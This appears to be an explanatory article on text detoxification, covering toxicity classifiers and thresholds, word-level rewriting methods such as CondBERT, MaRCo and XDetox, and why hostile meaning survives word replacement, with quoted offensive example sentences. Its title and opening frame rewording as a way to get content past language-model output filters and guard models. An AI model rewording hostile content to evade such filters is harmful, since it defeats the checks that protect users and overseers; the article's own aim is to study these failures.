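# Why replacing offensive words does not always remove toxicity, and how rewording gets past output filters

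## Toxicity, the classifiers that score it, and the filters that act on the score

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic text to remove the toxicity while keeping its non-toxic meaning. Researchers have built programs for this since at least 2018, and many work word by word. They replace the words that make a text look toxic, then run a toxicity classifier (a model that gives a text a toxicity score) over the result. If the score is low enough, the rewrite counts as clean. This check can fail because a sentence can lose every offensive word and keep its hostile meaning, and a classifier that reacts mostly to offensive words will then pass it. Companies also place classifiers between their language models and users, and rewording can get content past those checks for much the same reason.

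### What counts as toxic

Toxicity is language that insults, threatens or demeans. Measuring it requires a more exact definition, and researchers use different ones. The most influential comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google's parent company, Alphabet. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the kind that makes people leave a discussion.

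Hate speech is a narrower idea than toxicity. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Its protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, gender identity and sexual orientation. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a similar test for Southeast Asian languages, keeps this definition. This definition has no legal standing, and international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, as the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* points out. The choice of definition changes how even ordinary sentences are classified. "You make me sick", said to one person for reasons unrelated to any group, is toxic by Perspective's definition but is not hate speech by HateCheck's.

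Neither definition mentions particular words, and for good reason. Compare two invented sentences:

- "Damn, this stupid printer has eaten my homework again."
- "Women are lovely company, but nobody should trust them with a budget."

A program that looks for swearing would flag the printer sentence, which is rude but attacks nobody, and miss the budget sentence, which demeans half of humanity without using a rude word.

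Explicit toxicity is visible in the words themselves, such as slurs and swearing. Implicit toxicity lies in what a sentence claims, demands or implies without using offensive words, as in the remark about the budget. It often takes the form of a stereotype, a joke, sarcasm or a metaphor. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that keyword methods find explicit toxicity fairly easily, but that implicit toxicity is especially common in online communities that have learned to get around moderation.

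Implicit toxicity is also harder to collect, so classifiers have seen less of it. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) compared the datasets used to train and test classifiers, and put the implicit share of two well-known Twitter collections at 30.2% and 26.1%. A classifier trained on such data can do well on similar data by learning which words are bad. To fill the gap, they had the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. Of all these statements, 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs.

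Explicit and implicit toxicity score differently, though the size of the gap depends a lot on the test. When Röttger and colleagues ran Perspective on HateCheck in December 2020, it caught between 95.7% and 98.6% of the sentences that insulted a group openly, and 85.0% of those that did so by implication. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for a language model under DExperts, a method that steers the model away from toxic wording as it writes. The model's output was 100% safe on a set of prompts associated with explicit toxicity and 98.5% safe on prompts from ToxiGen. Both safety figures come from automatic scores with a cutoff of 0.5, so any implicit toxicity the scorer missed counted as safe.

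### Scores, thresholds and errors

A language model reads text as tokens, units that are whole words or parts of words. "Unfriendly" might reach the model as "un", "friend" and "ly". Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, write a text as a sequence of tokens, x = [t₁, …, t_d], and a toxicity classifier as a function f that maps x to a label. In practice most classifiers first compute a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and a threshold τ then turns the score into the label:

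f(x) = toxic if s(x) > τ, and not toxic otherwise.

Whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold τ, and the choice varies. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) use 0.5 in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They note that the field's best-known benchmark counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic in its paper but as non-toxic in its code. On GitHub, the maintainer of a similar open tool suggests 0.7 as a starting point. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for comment sections, rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default. A comment that scores 0.75 would therefore count as toxic under the first two thresholds but not the third.

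Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, describes the score as a measure of how similar a comment is to comments that people have called toxic. The same GitHub discussion quotes a more ambitious explanation, in which a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. That would be true only if someone had checked that the scores matched readers' judgments, and repeated the check every time the model changed. The history of Perspective, described below, gives reason to doubt it. It is safer to treat the score as a way of ranking comments, which a threshold then divides into two groups.

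Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false negative is a toxic text that the classifier calls safe, and a false positive is a harmless text that it calls toxic. Here are invented counts for 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic:

| | Flagged as toxic | Passed as safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not toxic | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that pass the filter, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the filter flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Raising the threshold lets more toxic comments through and flags fewer harmless ones, and lowering it does the opposite.

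The table also gives a first idea of how often a comment that passes the check is still toxic. Of the 830 comments that passed, 20 are toxic, or 2.4%, against 10% before the check. But that figure depends on how many of the comments were toxic to begin with. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 rewritten comments of which half are still hostile, it will pass 100 hostile comments and 450 harmless ones, so 18% of the comments it passes will be hostile. The error rates themselves also hold only for texts like those used to measure them.

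Real classifiers can be far more lopsided than this. On HateCheck's 3,728 sentences, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a cutoff of 50%, missed 10.5% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the others. SiftNinja, a commercial competitor, missed 91% and wrongly flagged 13.4%. These results date from 2020 and early 2021 and don't measure error rates on everyday comments, because Röttger and colleagues wrote the sentences to be difficult, with harmless cases that differ from hateful ones by a word or two. Perspective correctly classified 98% of the examples of harmless swearing, but only 3.8% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", where a negation makes a hateful phrase harmless.

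In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call it under-moderation when harmful content stays up and over-moderation when legitimate content is removed. They sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. All five under-moderated implicit hate speech and over-moderated both replies that argue against hate and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. These errors come from what the score responds to, and moving the threshold cannot fix both, because reducing one increases the other.

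### What happens to a flagged text

A platform or developer can block a flagged text before anyone reads it, delete the text or its offending part from where it already appears, or rewrite it and let the new version through.

Filters on users' posts commonly block a post or do something milder. Coral's add-on warns the commenter and rejects a comment that scores above the threshold. By default, a comment skips the toxicity check if no score arrives within 300 milliseconds. The forum software Discourse offered a plugin that could warn people before they posted or flag a post for a human moderator. With training data, developers usually score a large body of web text and delete what the classifier flags before training a model on it. If the classifier tends to wrongly flag African-American English or posts by gay and transgender people, the model will be trained on less of these people's writing.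 Bhan and colleagues mention both cleaning training data and helping human moderators as uses for automatic toxicity processing. Rewriting is attractive for both because it could keep worthwhile content that would otherwise be removed.

An output filter checks a language model's answer and blocks, replaces or flags it before the user sees it. OpenAI's moderation service, one of the five that Hartmann and colleagues audited, is the hate speech filter for ChatGPT.

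Rewriting relies on the classifier more than the other two responses do. Blocking a text requires one correct classification. A rewriting program uses the classifier to decide which texts to rewrite, often to choose which words to replace, and then to check the result. If the classifier cannot detect implicit toxicity, it cannot flag a rewrite that turns explicit toxicity into implicit toxicity.

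Many output filters are now guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google are well-known examples. A guard model can take its definition of toxicity from a written policy that the developer puts in front of the material to be judged. The study of Voat communities instead used a small toxicity classifier, a compact RoBERTa network trained on ToxiGen's examples, which gives any post a score between 0 and 1. Its definition of toxicity is whatever its training examples had in common. Nobody can find that definition by inspecting the model, and changing it means training the model again.

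*Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a language model as a toxicity judge in this way. Its policy covers content that mocks or trivialises the experiences of identity groups, which includes much implicit toxicity, and exempts academic discussion, quotation for analysis and sincere questions. Depending on the version of the task, the judge either labels a text toxic or not toxic, or grades it from 1 to 5, with the middle grade for texts on which reasonable reviewers could disagree.

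Datasets for training small classifiers also come with such instructions, written for the human annotators. Under one definition that *SMARTER* (2025) collects from earlier datasets, certain words do not by themselves make a text hate speech, and annotators should look at the context. Annotators can follow that instruction, but a small classifier may not learn it from their labels. A guard model receives the instruction with every input, which gives it a better chance of detecting implicit toxicity, though guard models also make mistakes when the same content is reworded. Whoever writes the policy in the prompt also chooses the definition, so two teams using the same guard model may be measuring different things.

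### How Perspective became the standard, and why it is closing

Perspective began with a single English model for toxicity. It grew to cover 18 languages and added scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and more. It was free, and researchers could send it a sentence and get back a score. By one count from 2026, 241 research papers had used or studied it. In 83, it was the baseline against which a new classifier was compared. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 examined Perspective itself.

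RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, did much to establish Perspective in language model research. It contains equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, each split into an opening and a continuation. In the standard test, a model continues the opening and Perspective scores the new text. A common measure is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations. HELM, a widely used public benchmark of language models, adopted the dataset, and developers of detoxification methods reported their progress on it.

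Jigsaw kept retraining the model behind Perspective, often without announcing it, so the same text could get different scores at different times. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings and found that 11,676 counted as toxic, down 46% from 21,744 in 2020. When they rescored the model outputs in HELM, 13 of the 37 models got a different share of toxic outputs, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The average worst-case toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method only months old, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% although the method hadn't changed. Anyone who compared new scores for one method with published scores for an older one could have mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's retraining for a better method.

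A less visible problem was that Perspective was used both to label the training data for DExperts and other methods and to grade their results. A method that learns from a scorer's labels can inherit its blind spots, and the same scorer will not penalize it for them. Good results therefore show agreement with Perspective, which is weaker evidence than agreement with human readers. Outsiders could not trace the blind spots to their source, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training comments or what instructions they were given. In one 2021 test, an insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi, and no one outside the company could establish why.

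Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the end date for Perspective. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with migration. Researchers have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026, so that later work can still be compared with old results. The archive won't include new rewrites that detoxification programs produce after the shutdown, so those rewrites will have no Perspective scores.

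## How a token-level detoxifier finds and replaces words

A token-level detoxifier edits text word by word. It locates offensive words, replaces them and checks the result. Programs differ most in how they locate the words, and some skip the check.

In an invented example, the sentence "You people are idiots and should not be allowed to vote" has a toxicity score of 0.92. The program deletes one word at a time and scores what remains. Deleting "idiots" lowers the score to 0.35, while deleting any other word changes it very little. The program therefore hides "idiots" and has a language model predict a word for the gap, which gives "mistaken". The new sentence, "You people are mistaken and should not be allowed to vote", scores 0.31, so it passes if the threshold is 0.5.

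The program worked as designed. It found the word that most affected the score and replaced it with a milder one, which gave the sentence a passing score. The insult is gone, but the sentence is still a demand that a group of people lose the vote.

### Word lists and learned weights

A program can find toxic words by looking them up in a list. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), the page of a competition in which teams test their detoxifiers on the same sentences, provides lists of toxic keywords in 15 languages. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, counted 140,517 entries in the Russian list and 133 in the Hindi list. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, attribute such differences in length to the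 resources available for each language rather than to how much its speakers swear.

El Attar and colleagues wrote separate matching rules for different languages. English needs only whole-word matching, but Russian and Ukrainian words change their endings, so the program also compares stems. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so the program searches for strings of characters. Even a correctly matched word may not be offensive in context. Their example list includes "nazi", which is an insult in a quarrel between users but a historical term in a sentence about 1933.

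Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, used learned weights instead of a hand-made list. Their program, CondBERT, contained a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and adds up one weight per word:

log(s / (1 − s)) = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(t_d)

Here s is the toxicity score, b is a constant, and w(t) is the weight of the word t. Training gives a word a large weight if it appears mostly in toxic comments. CondBERT used these weights as toxicity scores for individual words and masked every word above a cutoff. The cutoff varied by sentence because a fixed one could mask nothing in a mildly rude sentence and half the words in a very abusive one.

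The classifier gives each word the same weight wherever it occurs, so it amounts to a long list of weighted words, and like any list it can have gaps. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which CondBERT left an ableist slur in place.

### Disagreement between two language models

MaRCo, which Hallinan and colleagues presented in 2023, finds toxic words without a list or a classifier. They started with two copies of BART, a language model that learns by reconstructing damaged text. They further trained one copy, the expert, on a million non-toxic comments and the other, the anti-expert, on 100,000 openly toxic ones.

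MaRCo hides each token of a sentence in turn, and both copies predict what belongs in the gap. Each prediction is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the expert's probabilities P⁺ and the anti-expert's probabilities P⁻ are much the same, polite and abusive writers would probably fill the gap in the same way. After "You people are", the two will probably differ a lot. MaRCo measures the difference at position i as

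d_i = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺), where KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A(x) log(A(x) / B(x))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. (Hallinan and colleagues call d_i the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that name normally refers to a related formula that compares each distribution with the average of the two.) The program masks every token whose distance is more than 1.2 times the sentence's mean distance.

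MaRCo hides each token while testing it, so d_i depends only on the words around it. "You people are wonderful" and "You people are idiots" differ only in their last word, so MaRCo would mark both "wonderful" and "idiots". The replacement step must therefore be able to restore harmless words.

MaRCo can find words that no list of insults would contain. One test sentence alluded to slavery through a remark about picking cotton. Hallinan and colleagues report that MaRCo replaced "cotton", while CondBERT left the allusion in place.

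### Attribution: how much each word moves the score

An attribution is a number for each token that measures how much the token contributed to the classifier's score. The deletion test on the voting sentence is a version of it called leave-one-out:

a_i = s(x) − s(x without t_i)

For "idiots" that gives 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. The sentence has 11 words, so the program runs the classifier 12 times, once on the full sentence and once for each deletion.

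*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula without a word list. It repairs a language model's weights instead of editing its text, but it has to find the offending token first. It rescores the model's output after each new token until the score crosses a threshold, then applies leave-one-out to a short window ending at that token. The token whose removal lowers the score most marks the place to repair.

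Leave-one-out fails when either of two offensive words is enough to keep the score high. Suppose "You idiots are fools" scores 0.95, a version with only one of the insults scores 0.90, and a version with neither scores 0.05. (These scores are invented too.) Deleting either insult lowers the score by only 0.05 because the other remains. Each word therefore appears nearly harmless, although deleting both would lower the score by 0.90.

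Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players, solve this by averaging a token's effect over every order in which the program could add the tokens. Adding "idiots" before "fools" raises the score from 0.05 to 0.90, an effect of 0.85. Adding it after "fools" raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95, an effect of 0.05. The average is 0.45. "Fools" also gets 0.45, and the two values add up to 0.90, the difference between the score with both insults and the score with neither.

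The drawback is that an exact calculation requires scoring every possible subset of the words, which means 2¹¹, or 2,048, versions of the voting sentence. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, estimates the values by scoring only a sample of those subsets.

Using gradients takes less computation. A classifier represents each token as a row of numbers, and a gradient measures how the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. The integrated gradients method adds up the gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one, which gives each token its share of the score.

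The choice of method depends partly on access to the classifier. Bhan and colleagues recommend KernelSHAP when the classifier is a closed service that returns only scores, and integrated gradients when its gradients are available. They point out that full access to the model also provides its attention weights, which reflect how strongly it draws on each token, without extra computation. They tried all three methods in CF-Detox, a program that edits a text until a classifier changes its label, and the results barely differed. On DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier, a separate toxicity classifier passed between 81.6% and 84.0% of the rewrites when a BERT model guided the edits.

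Switching from MaRCo's disagreement test to attribution made a bigger difference. In *XDetox*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) kept MaRCo's way of filling gaps but used DecompX to choose which words to mask. DecompX traces each token's contribution through the layers of a toxicity classifier. On DynaHate, the average Perspective score of the rewrites fell from 0.261 with MaRCo to 0.209 with XDetox. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, since words that strongly influence one toxicity classifier are likely to influence another.

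Attribution explains the classifier's score, so it can identify a harmful phrase only if that phrase affects the score. In the voting example, the words of the demand get low attributions because the classifier gives the demand a low score.

Researchers can also have people mark the toxic words in texts and train a model to find them, a task called toxic span detection. He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Prompt Once*, did this with 7,888 marked texts. Their model writes out the sentence without its toxic words, and a program compares the two versions to find the missing words. Their best F1 score was 0.643. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model marks text that people left unmarked or misses text that they marked. The human marks are debatable. In one example, people marked "imbeciles" and "jerk" but not "rent-a-cops" later in the same sentence.

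### Filling the gap

The easiest edit is deletion. PAN's competition includes a reference method called Delete, which only removes every word on the list, often leaving broken sentences. He et al. give "what a bad excuse for a reason" as a good rewrite of the comment "what a chicken crap excuse for a reason". Deleting "crap" instead produces "what a chicken excuse for a reason".

Deleting the offensive word from the voting example leaves "You people are and should not be allowed to vote", which scores 0.35, already low enough to pass the threshold. The replacement word therefore does little to reduce toxicity as the classifier measures it, and mainly makes the sentence grammatical.

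CondBERT filled its gaps with BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. The approach's main practical advantage is that it needs no parallel data, meaning toxic sentences paired with clean rewrites that people usually have to write by hand. An earlier version for Russian, in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021), already had this advantage.

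Plain word prediction often fills the gap in an abusive sentence with another insult, because that is the most likely word. Dale and colleagues therefore added a penalty that made toxic substitutes less likely. They also let BERT fill one gap with several words, since the polite equivalent of a rude word may be a phrase.

A model that looks for a word to fit a gap can also reverse a sentence's meaning, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" fit many of the same gaps. Dale and colleagues found errors of this kind in CondBERT's output, and newer programs make them too. In an example Lee and colleagues use to illustrate XDetox, "An ugly life for an ugly man" becomes "An amazing life for an ordinary man". The new sentence contains no insult, but it makes the opposite claim about the man's life.

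MaRCo used three models to choose each word. The base model, an ordinary BART, read the original sentence, while the expert and the anti-expert read the version with the masks. Each model gave every candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and MaRCo combined the three:

P = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and softmax converts the combined scores into probabilities. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the expert pulls towards its own choices and how strongly the anti-expert pushes away from its choices. For a collection of microaggressions, Hallinan and colleagues set α₁ to 1.5 and α₂ to 4.25. With those weights and some invented logits, the gap in the voting sentence might work out like this:

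| Candidate | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idiots | 8 | 1 | 4 | −7.5 |
| mistaken | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1.0 |

The base model gives "idiots" a high logit because the word is in the sentence it is copying. The anti-expert also gives it a high logit, but this one is subtracted with a weight of more than four. The combined logit for "mistaken" is therefore 6.5 higher than the one for "idiots", which softmax turns into odds of about 665 to 1. Where the expert and the anti-expert roughly agree, their logits do little to separate the candidates, and the base model restores the original word. "Wonderful" could remain in "You people are wonderful" for this reason.

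In Hallinan and colleagues' main example, MaRCo changes "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person" to "Just talk like a good person". This removes the racial comparison, but the advice still implies that something is wrong with how the listener talks.

### Checking the result and knowing when to stop

CondBERT and MaRCo edited each text once and did not score the finished sentence. Hallinan and colleagues had scored MaRCo's output earlier, when choosing its settings. For two of their three datasets, they tried 648 combinations of settings on development sentences and kept the one with the best automatic results, including Perspective's toxicity scores. This tuned MaRCo to do well on average, but it could still rewrite an individual sentence badly.

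XDetox generates several versions of each sentence, adds up the toxicity attributions in each and outputs the one with the lowest total. This lowered the average Perspective score on DynaHate a little further, from 0.209 to 0.197. However, the least toxic version can still be toxic, because XDetox does not require it to meet any threshold.

A stricter design scores the rewrite again and accepts it only if its toxicity score is below a threshold. Lai-Lopez and colleagues trained a small classifier for this, set the threshold at 0.5, and sent any output that scored higher through the rewriting model again. The second pass improved some sentences but turned others into generic text such as "Please be kind", whatever the input. A check for toxicity alone would accept that text.

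A program that edits a sentence repeatedly also needs a rule for when to stop trying. FORGE, by Hsu and colleagues, undoes any change that raises the sentence's toxicity score. It stops when no part of the output scores above the threshold. It also stops when the changes have used up a fixed budget, when it reaches the maximum number of steps, or when its solver keeps failing. Such a program should record why it stopped, because the output may still score above the threshold.

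The threshold determines how much the program edits a text. In the voting example, the program stops at 0.31 because the threshold is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the same sentence would fail, and the program would look for another word to replace even though no offensive words remain.

### Why word lists are still in use

Token-level editing is fast. CondBERT and MaRCo each took about 30 seconds to produce 100 rewrites on one graphics card. Their underlying models are tiny by current standards. CondBERT's BERT has 110 million parameters, and each of MaRCo's three BART models has 139 million.

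Replacing individual words also changes the text less than rewriting the whole sentence. Bhan and colleagues measured how close each program's output stayed to the original wording on three collections of toxic text, with 100% meaning no change. CondBERT scored between 47% and 68%, while ParaGeDi, which paraphrases the whole sentence, scored between 31% and 37%.

Small edits are easy to review. A moderator can see that a program changed "idiots" to "mistaken" and can reject the change or consider what else in the sentence needs changing. If the program uses a word list, the moderator can also fix a recurring error by adding or removing an entry, without retraining anything.

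By 2025 CondBERT and plain deletion were mostly used as baselines for newer systems. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which used a language model to produce 8,276 pairs of hateful and detoxified texts, includes both in its comparison. But word lists were still used as parts of larger systems, such as the entry from Lai-Lopez and colleagues to PAN's 2025 competition, which finished ninth. It puts markers around every listed word in the input, then gives the marked text to a rewriting model with 3.7 billion parameters, along with an instruction to pay special attention to those words. The model can rewrite the whole sentence, so the list only guides it.

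The competition gave teams a reason to use word lists. PAN provided lists for all 15 languages but parallel training data for only nine. The other six were Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Lai-Lopez and colleagues also used the lists for those six languages to make training data, inserting toxic words into template sentences to create 600 artificial pairs. PAN limited the task to explicit toxicity, leaving out sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hate with no neutral content, so most of what a program has to find is words that can be listed.

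El Attar and colleagues add that a language model may be worse at recognising offensive words if its developers filtered its training data for toxicity, and that a word list can supply some of the missing knowledge. A list also costs far less than thousands of handwritten rewrites. Researchers have not settled on the best way to use one. Some programs delete the listed words, and others mask or tag them. El Attar and colleagues instead name the matching words in the prompt and tell the model to remove them while keeping the meaning.

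The test used GPT-4.1-mini in all 15 languages and counted any vulgar or profane text as toxic, whether or not it insulted anyone. Giving the model a list of words to remove raised its overall score, which combines non-toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency, from 0.33 to 0.41. Similarity rose from 0.74 to 0.85, but non-toxicity fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The older GPT-3.5-turbo improved on all three measures, so a list does not always reduce non-toxicity. The likely reason for GPT-4.1-mini's result is that it removed the listed words but left more of the rest of the sentence alone, including some text the classifier still rated as toxic.

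## Why hostile meaning survives the replacement

A token-level edit can remove toxicity only when the toxicity comes from particular words. Ordinary words can also identify a target, say something hostile about it, and convey the writer's attitude toward it.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) presents a scheme for labelling Reddit comments. Annotators write down what a comment implies, then record whom the implication is about, whether it concerns that target's situation, inherent qualities or behaviour, and how far the writer believes, wants or intends it. A threat, for example, is an intention to put someone in a bad situation in the future, whatever words the writer uses. If a comment demands that "you people" lose the vote, replacing "idiots" with "mistaken" doesn't change the target, the bad situation or the writer's wish for it.

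### Words that are harmless apart and hostile together

Editing word by word makes sense if the toxicity score is roughly a sum of contributions from single words:

s(x) ≈ b + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d

Here b is the score of an empty text and a_i is the contribution of token t_i, which stays the same whatever the other tokens are. CondBERT's bag-of-words classifier has this form, except that it adds log-odds instead of scores. If the formula held, replacing the words that contribute most would lower the score by a predictable amount, and a sentence without such words would be non-toxic.

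Suppose a classifier scores the slogan "Foreigners out" as a sensible reader would, giving 0 to an empty text, 0 to each word alone, and 1 to the two together. No set of contributions fits these four scores. The empty text gives b = 0, the single words then give a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0, and the formula predicts 0 for the slogan. The score of 1 comes from the combination of the two words, and a sum over single words has no term for that combination.

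The methods for locating toxic words treat this case very differently:

| Method | "Foreigners" | "out" | What the program edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | Either word if it edits one at a time, both if it masks every word above a cutoff |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | The same, but nothing at all if the cutoff is above ½ |

Leave-one-out gives each word an attribution of 1 because deleting either one takes the score from 1 to 0. The two attributions add up to 2, although the full score is only 1. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the words. The word added first adds nothing and the second raises the score by 1, so each word averages one half.

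Both attribution methods therefore detect that something is wrong. Leave-one-out also suggests that the problem is a combination of words, because its attributions add up to more than the total, which could not happen if the words contributed independently. Shapley values always add up to the total, so they give no such clue. Two rude words that each added 0.5, regardless of their neighbours, would also get Shapley values of 0.5. Replacing one of those would leave a score of 0.5, while replacing "out" leaves a score of 0. A program that relies on Shapley values has to make an edit and rescore the sentence to tell the two cases apart.

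Replacing words can also change the meaning. A language model that replaces the first word of "Foreigners out" might well produce "Lights out", which is clean but has nothing to do with the original. Changing the second word to "welcome" reverses the message. Because the demand is the whole message, any replacement that removes the toxicity changes what the writer said. Some texts therefore have no clean version that keeps their meaning.

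Adding an ordinary insult makes the problem worse. In "Foreigners out, idiots", suppose that the insult and the slogan are each enough for a score of 1. Leave-one-out then gives all three words 0, the same failure as with two insults in one sentence. The Shapley values are two thirds for "idiots" and one sixth for each of the other two words, because "idiots" raises the score in four of the six orders in which the program could add the words, and each of the others does so in one. A program that edits the word with the highest value removes "idiots" and leaves the slogan.

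With the ideal classifier in this example, the slogan would still score 1 and the program would continue. A real classifier that has mostly learned to recognise offensive words may give the slogan a low score, and then the program stops and reports success. Better attribution can't fix this error. Even a large language model misses much implied hostility. Schouten and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 47 English comments in which all three annotators had found a toxic implication, and it found none in 14 of them.

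### What the edit leaves behind

Two teams from PAN's 2025 competition checked their own programs' rewrites for remaining toxicity. Lai-Lopez and colleagues read English rewrites and samples of 20 rewrites in each of several other languages, using GPT-4o to translate the non-English ones because no native speakers took part. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, read 150 pairs of originals and rewrites in each of the 15 languages. Their program, built on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, had the best average automatic score in the competition. Both programs marked or listed the offensive words for a language model that could rewrite the whole sentence. A program that can only swap words has fewer ways to avoid the same mistakes.

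Stereotypes survive replacement most easily because the offensive word is often only an intensifier. Removing "damn" from "Those damn accountants would sell their own grandmothers" still leaves the accusation that accountants are unscrupulous. Stereotypes can also contain no negative words. The scheme in *ToxiREX* covers praise for one group that implies the inferiority of others, such as the claim that a particular race invented civilisation.

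People who design detoxifiers can overlook this kind of remnant. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) tested commercial language models on Tatar, using a prompt that included a few examples of good rewrites. In one example, a sentence meaning roughly "Only the grave will reform such animals!" becomes "Nothing will reform such people!" The rewrite no longer calls anyone an animal or mentions death, but it still means that a group of people is beyond hope.

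Lai-Lopez and colleagues give an example in which an obscene insult to New Zealanders became "New Zealanders need to get a mention". They describe this as a retained stereotype, but it reads more like nonsense. An analyst who has seen the original may find more hostility in a rewrite than a new reader would.

Threats and demands survive because verbs and conditions express them. "Shut up, moron, or I'll find out where you live" can become "Please be quiet, or I'll find out where you live", which is politer and arguably more frightening. In the clearest real case, Lai-Lopez and colleagues' program received a message demanding that someone describe the size of her breasts and promising to stop in return. The program only replaced the slang word for breasts with the standard one, so the sexual demand and the pressure in "and I'll stop" remained.

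Lai-Lopez and colleagues discuss this rewrite as an example of over-detoxification, although the program did too little. They suggest "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop" as a better version. That removes the sexual content, but only by changing what the writer asks for, and the promise to stop still implies that the writer is bothering someone who wants to be left alone.

Some replacements are themselves insults, though milder ones. Dang and D'Elia found that their program often used words on the border between polite and impolite, and used "idiot" especially often. In a French comment that said a team defended like "sluts", the program changed the word to "idiots". An angry Italian post lost its obscenities but still called its readers losers and idiots. Both rewrites are still insulting, and therefore toxic, even if a classifier scores them below its threshold.

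Sarcasm and insinuation are harder to edit because the hostile meaning is implied. Schouten and colleagues distinguish between asserting something harmful in inoffensive words and saying one thing while implying another. Stereotypes and demands are usually the first kind. A program can delete "bloody" from "Brilliant, another bloody genius who learned to drive by post", but the insult is "genius", which is normally praise. "Funny how the till is always short when he's on shift" implies that a man is stealing, but contains no offensive word for a word-by-word editor to find. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, list weak handling of implicit toxicity among the limitations of their rewriting model, and add that human annotators sometimes miss such meanings too.

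An edit can turn an explicit insult into an insinuation. Lai-Lopez and colleagues' program shortened "You're a b**** and you know it" to "You know it". Anyone who has followed the quarrel can still guess what "it" refers to.

That guess requires context, and sometimes the hostility comes entirely from the context. "Send them all back" is a reasonable comment about faulty kettles but a hostile one about a boatload of refugees. *ToxiREX* includes a real example from a discussion of Ukrainian refugees who had joined a Pride parade in Warsaw. One user asked why a foreigner should have the right to tell another country how to run itself. The comment doesn't mention Ukrainians or refugees, but annotators who had read the thread took it to mean that the refugees were behaving badly.

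PAN's competition gives programs one sentence at a time, so they could not have made that connection. Coded terms raise a similar difficulty, because seeing their hostility takes outside knowledge that only some readers have. A detoxifier for discussion forums should therefore read at least the post and the comment the user is replying to, and so should anyone who judges its output.

### Too little correction and too much

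Dang and D'Elia attribute some of their program's errors to the lack of a clear boundary between toxic and non-toxic text. Their main example is Hebrew, where the test sentences were often political and the annotations grouped explicit insults with disapproval of politicians and partisan hate speech. The program sometimes removed legitimate political criticism along with the insult, and sometimes removed the insult but left implicit hostility in place.

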